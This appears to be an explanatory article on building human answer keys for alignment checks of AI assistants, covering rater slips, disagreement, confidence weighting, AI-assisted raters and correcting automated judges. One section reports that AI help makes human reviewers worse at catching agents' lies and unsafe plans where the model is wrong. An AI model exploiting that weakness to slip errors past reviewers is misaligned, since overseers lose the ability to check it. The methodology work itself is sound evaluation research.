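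Shirali proves that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only shows disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users have to look. The proof assumes that users are fully rational when they decide whether to open an item and whether to click, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. But the idea would be easy to try in an answer key. After choosing a reply, a judge could press a button to say that she was drawn to it but does not think an agent should be rewarded for it. If the button changes the verdict on many queries, the designer has found a conflict that the choices alone would have hidden.

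## Planning a full set of queries

Repeats, rewordings and new items all share one budget. Suppose a designer can pay for 1,200 human answers to check whether an assistant judges harm as people do. Each query shows a chatbot's reply and asks, "Would this reply help someone cause serious harm?" The assistant answers the same queries. The designer hires 40 people, trains them on a written definition of harm, and gives each of them 30 queries. In the first session, each person judges 20 new items. A week later, they judge five of those items again in the same words and another five in a second wording that ought to mean the same. That makes 800 new items, 200 exact repeats and 200 rewordings.

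### What 1,200 answers can measure

Suppose people change 18% of their answers on the exact repeats, which implies a slip rate *e* of 10%. With 200 repeats, the 18% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A one-point change in retest disagreement changes the estimate of *e* by 0.625 points, so the standard error of *e* is 1.7 points.

The designer wants to know *d*, the share of items on which the assistant is wrong. If *d* is 5%, the assistant should match 86% of the first answers. Chance variation in those 800 answers gives *d* a standard error of 1.5 points, and uncertainty about *e* contributes another 1.9. Combined as the square root of the sum of squares, they give a standard error of about 2.5 points. This estimate is slightly too high, because the repeated items enter both calculations and some of the chance error cancels out.

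The table shows the effect of moving 100 answers from one group to another. It assumes that the second wording really reverses people's judgment on a share *f* = 14% of items.

| New items | Exact repeats | Rewordings | Standard error of *e* | Of *d* | Of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 200 | 1.7 points | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 700 | 300 | 200 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 900 | 100 | 200 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
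| 700 | 200 | 300 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 900 | 200 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

Replacing 100 new items with repeats improves all three estimates, so the original plan has slightly too few repeats. Replacing another 100 improves them very little. Every version measures the effect of wording poorly, so a designer with this budget can only hope to detect a large effect.

### Writing up the result

Suppose the assistant matches 672 of the 800 first answers, and people change 36 of 200 answers on exact repeats and 54 of 200 on rewordings. The designer could report:

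> The assistant matched 84% of the human answers. People changed 18% of their answers on exact repeats, which implies that 10% of answers are slips. Allowing for slips, the assistant is wrong on about 7.5% of items (95% interval: 3% to 12%). The error limit set in advance was 10%, which falls within that interval, so the assistant neither passes nor fails. People reverse their judgment on about 14% of items (3% to 25%) when given the second wording.

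Developers will also want to know which items the assistant got wrong, and here matches and mismatches differ a lot in value. With these figures, only about 1 match in 100 hides a mistake by the assistant. But when the assistant contradicts a single human answer, the human slipped 58% of the time. If the person gave that answer twice, the figure drops to 13%. A sensible rule is therefore to pass an item when the assistant matches every human answer to it, fail it when the assistant contradicts two answers that agree, and leave the rest undecided:

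| Items | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answered twice in the same words | 150 | 14 | 36 |
| 200 answered in both wordings | 131 | 15 | 54 |
| 400 answered once | 336 | 0 | 64 |
| All 800 | 617 | 29 | 154 |

The designer can collect more answers for the 64 single mismatches, but should use them only to sort those items. Rechecking only the assistant's misses can raise its score but never lower it, so the 84% must not change.

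### Separating disagreement from inconsistency

The plan assumes that trained judges share one settled view of each item. If they don't, some mismatches come from real differences between people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of variation in people's answers: the difficulty of the item, stable differences between people, and one person's variation from one occasion to the next. For example, someone without medical training may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, while someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth may get it wrong once when tired.

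To separate real disagreement from inconsistency, the designer needs to put the same question to each judge more than once and to more than one judge. Suppose one person's two answers differ on 18% of items, and two people's answers differ on 26%. The formula for the effect of wording also applies here and gives (0.26 − 0.18)/0.64, so two people really disagree on about 12.5% of items. If two people's answers also differed on 18% of items, there would be no sign of real disagreement.

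That comparison matters because people are least consistent on the items they disagree about. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from 102 radiologists who had judged up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. In a second dataset, 13 physicians changed 13% of their diagnoses of spine images. The more the experts disagreed about a case, the more likely each was to change their diagnosis, whether or not the majority was right. A split panel could therefore mean that people hold different values, or that everyone finds the case hard.

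Ignoring real disagreement between judges distorts an assistant's measured error rate. Suppose an assistant always follows the majority's settled view, and each judge holds a minority view on about 7% of items. A designer who corrects only for slips will conclude that the assistant is wrong on about 7% of items. Whether a minority view counts as a mistake depends on what the key is for. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one shared truth from tasks where each person has their own. The designer can include minority views in the judges' error rate when the truth is shared, but otherwise it is better to report how opinion divides and score the assistant against each group.

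Some disagreements disappear on review. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, at first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the cases where they differed, corrected errors, and counted compatible answers as agreement. After that, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Asking judges whether they consider the other answer valid adds little work to any plan.

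### More judges or more items

For an overall score, it is usually better to collect answers on more items than to collect more answers per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets it simulated, significantly so at 14. An item's second extra label helped predict the remaining labels less than half as much as its first extra label did.

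There are exceptions. In the simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), extra items helped most when the researchers compared two models by how often each came closer to people's ratings, but extra raters helped most when they compared them by average distance from those ratings. With average distance, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. The standard errors in the plan above ignore such habits, so they are somewhat too small if a few of the 40 judges are much stricter or more careless than the rest.

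The number of judges can also change what a study measures. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines how toxicity spreads in online comments. Its target risk ratio is near 1.63 with one rater per label and 2.39 with all available raters. A designer therefore can't switch from single answers to majority votes halfway through and treat the results as one series.

For the harm check, one answer per item is enough to estimate the overall figure. Extra judges are worth paying for on items that need their own verdict, and on a sample large enough to measure real disagreement. Even with 200 second opinions, the 12.5% figure would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points.

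### Weighting answers by confidence

UK AISI's agenda includes the question of whether people's stated confidence could determine how much weight their answers get. In theory it can. If people's evidence is independent and someone's answer has a probability *c* of being right, the best weight for it is log(c/(1 − c)). *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one student is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent and two others are 51% sure that he is guilty. The weights are 1.15, 0.04 and 0.04, so the first student outvotes the other two.

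They tested this on 21 students in seven groups of three. Each student saw a different sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. A simple majority vote was right 66.7% of the time, while the weighted vote and groups that talked it over were each right 76.2% of the time.

The conditions were close to ideal for weighting answers by confidence. Each student had separate evidence, earlier work had shown that people judge their own confidence well on this task, and in half of the scenarios one confident person was supposed to outvote two unsure ones. But people who judge the same chatbot reply share the same evidence, including anything misleading in it. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy on many tasks. When people judged research for *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the correlation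 between confidence and being right was 0.056 for experts and 0.095 for juniors. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, weighting by confidence did not improve the pooled answer.

Weighting judgments by confidence can also strengthen a shared error. In the model that Litvinova and colleagues use, taking the more confident of two conflicting diagnoses helps on cases that most experts get right and hurts on cases that most get wrong. A polished report with a fake source belongs to the second group. Asking for confidence takes little effort, but the designer should use it as a weight only after checking that it tracks accuracy on items with known answers.

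### Discussion and time

The best-known evidence for discussion is *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas et al., 2017). The study asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. According to *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, other researchers have replicated this in several settings, but some studies find that social influence causes herding, and it is still unclear which procedures account for the difference. In the survival study, groups that talked did no better than a statistical pooling of their members' separate answers.

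Discussion also makes answers depend on one another. In an experiment for *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, deliberation hardly changed the average verdict, but people's individual verdicts afterwards clustered around their group's decision. If 100 people discuss an item in 20 groups and each group becomes unanimous, the designer has only 20 independent answers. A 60% majority then has a standard error of 11 points, instead of the 5 points it would have with 100 independent answers. A group's estimate of the Eiffel Tower's height can be checked against the actual height, but a group that converges on a harm judgment may only have followed its most persuasive member.

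A designer who wants discussion should collect private answers first, keep the groups small and separate, and record both rounds. Discussion makes most sense for undecided items, where someone may have noticed a detail that the others missed.

Judges need enough time to read everything, but paying them to spend longer on a close call is unlikely to help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. How people use the time may matter more. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies. This is only a correlation, and hard items probably cause both the going back and forth and the disagreement.

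### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can search for evidence faster than a person can. The most careful experiment on whether this helps is Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the full version of work that Bridgers and colleagues first presented in 2024. Human raters and an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The researchers also tried giving the humans only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less:

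| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people taking the 280 sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Human judgments helped because the human majority was right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences, while the AI was right on only 60.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, which slightly inflates the result. Practice may also explain part of the last gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw the evidence worked later and many had done the task before. In a cleaner comparison between separate groups, evidence raised individual accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

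When the assistant showed raters only its evidence, they did better than unaided raters where it was right (79.3% instead of 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. When it also showed its reasoning and verdict, they did better still where it was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing verdicts with confidence scores made their judgments worse.

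Shi and colleagues found less benefit on a broader set of safety tasks, including spotting lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, chosen so that both people and models would make mistakes. Unaided three-person committees were right 62.5% of the time. With one kind of help, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, they were right 61.7% of the time. With another, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, they were right 64.5% of the time. These small changes hide a much larger one:

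| Help from | Committee accuracy where that model was wrong, unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People with AI help did better on items the model got right and worse on items it got wrong. The researchers hid Sonnet's confidence and the ranking of its suggestions, so those cues can't explain the drop with Sonnet's help. People who worked with Gemini did see its confidence, which may have swayed them. Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence did not help either, since even the best method for each of 260 combinations averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The comparison between aided and unaided people was not randomised, but the drop is large and similar for both kinds of help.

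This is the worst kind of error for an alignment check. Suppose the agent under test runs on the same model as the assistant and gets 100 items wrong. An unaided committee would answer about 37 of them correctly, and an aided one about 21. Retest disagreement might well fall too, since people who follow the same suggestion twice give the same answer twice. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, points out that higher agreement can mean less noise or the loss of real differences between people.

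Using another company's model as the assistant is only a partial defence, because the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.41 between people and models. It is safer to record each judge's own answer first, then show evidence without a verdict, and to have judges answer a few hundred items without the assistant as a comparison. For questions of value, the assistant should probably provide only facts, such as whether a described method would work. Bridgers and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so an assistant that talks a judge out of a value judgment has not obviously corrected an error.

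### Correcting an automated judge

Many designers have a language model grade most of the outputs and use people only to check the grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out two ways to correct the model's figure with a small human sample. Suppose an automated judge reads 10,000 of the assistant's own replies and flags 18% as harmful. People then read a random 400 of them:

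| | People say harmful | People say harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the reply | 32 | 36 |
| Judge does not flag it | 8 | 324 |

*Prediction-powered inference* measures the judge's average bias on the human sample and subtracts it. The judge flagged 17% of the 400 replies and people flagged 10%, so its bias is 7 points, and subtracting that from the judge's 18% gives 11%. A *misclassification correction*, such as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the judge's two error rates. The judge flagged 80% of the harmful replies and 10% of the harmless ones, which gives (18% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), or 11.4%.

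The 400 human answers alone give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 1.5 points. Both corrections increase the standard error here, to 1.7 points for subtracting the bias and 2.3 for the misclassification correction. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, which weights the judge's scores by how well they track the human answers, lowers the standard error to about 1.3, roughly what 570 human answers alone would give. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that even this version can do worse than the human answers alone if the judge's scores correlate too weakly with them. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.05 with 400 human answers and 0.2 with 27.

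The misclassification correction is useful when the human sample has a different mix of harmful and harmless replies from the full set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction's bias stayed below 0.7 points under such shifts, while a rival method's bias reached 14 points. Designers often want a different mix, because a random sample contains few of the judge's worst mistakes. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of job postings belong to the class of interest and the model misses 55% of those, yet a random check of 250 postings finds only about 18 misses.

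#### Errors in the human answers

Both methods treat the human answers as the truth, so they correct the judge towards whatever people said, slips included. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that applying the misclassification correction to people as well can undo this, if their error rates are known:

true rate = (rate people report − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

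If people slip on 10% of all replies, as in the plan above, the corrected 11% becomes (11% − 10%)/(90% − 10%), or about 1%. Nearly all of the apparent harm would be harmless replies that people flagged by mistake. If people wrongly flag only 2% of harmless replies but still miss 10% of harmful ones, the result is about 10%. The designer therefore needs to know how often people flag harmless replies, not just their average slip rate.

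*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) proposes a two-step correction. Experts decide the right answers for part of the human-labeled sample, and the designer uses their verdicts to correct the other human answers, then uses those corrected answers to correct the automated judge's. In simulations, this works when the non-expert answers help predict the experts' verdicts. Any error that the experts share with everyone else remains in the final figure.

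### When not to use the answers

Some sets of answers are too poor for any correction to save, and a designer should look for the signs before scoring an agent:

- People agree with one another barely more than chance would predict. In a pilot for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), agreement between human raters had a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two strongest models reached 0.60 with each other, which shows that agreement between automated judges is no substitute. The next version of the protocol will require measured human agreement before anyone scores a judge against the labels.
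- People change more than about 40% of their answers on exact repeats. The slip rate is then nearly 30%, and the correction more than doubles every other uncertainty.
- The agent passes in one wording and fails in the other, or the verdict depends on which judges the designer excluded.
- Judges agree with themselves and each other but miss planted errors, such as a fake source, or their answers closely follow something superficial, such as the length of the reply.
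- Agreement rises after discussion or AI help, while accuracy on items with known answers does not.
- The corrected error rate is clearly negative. With a slip rate of 10%, an agent that matches 95% of answers comes out wrong on −6% of items, so either the estimated slip rate is too high or the agent is reproducing people's mistakes.
- Most people choose "no opinion", or most items end up undecided.

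Collecting more answers of the same kind won't fix any of these problems. The designer has to change the question, the judges or the help the judges get, and then run a new pilot before spending the rest of the budget.
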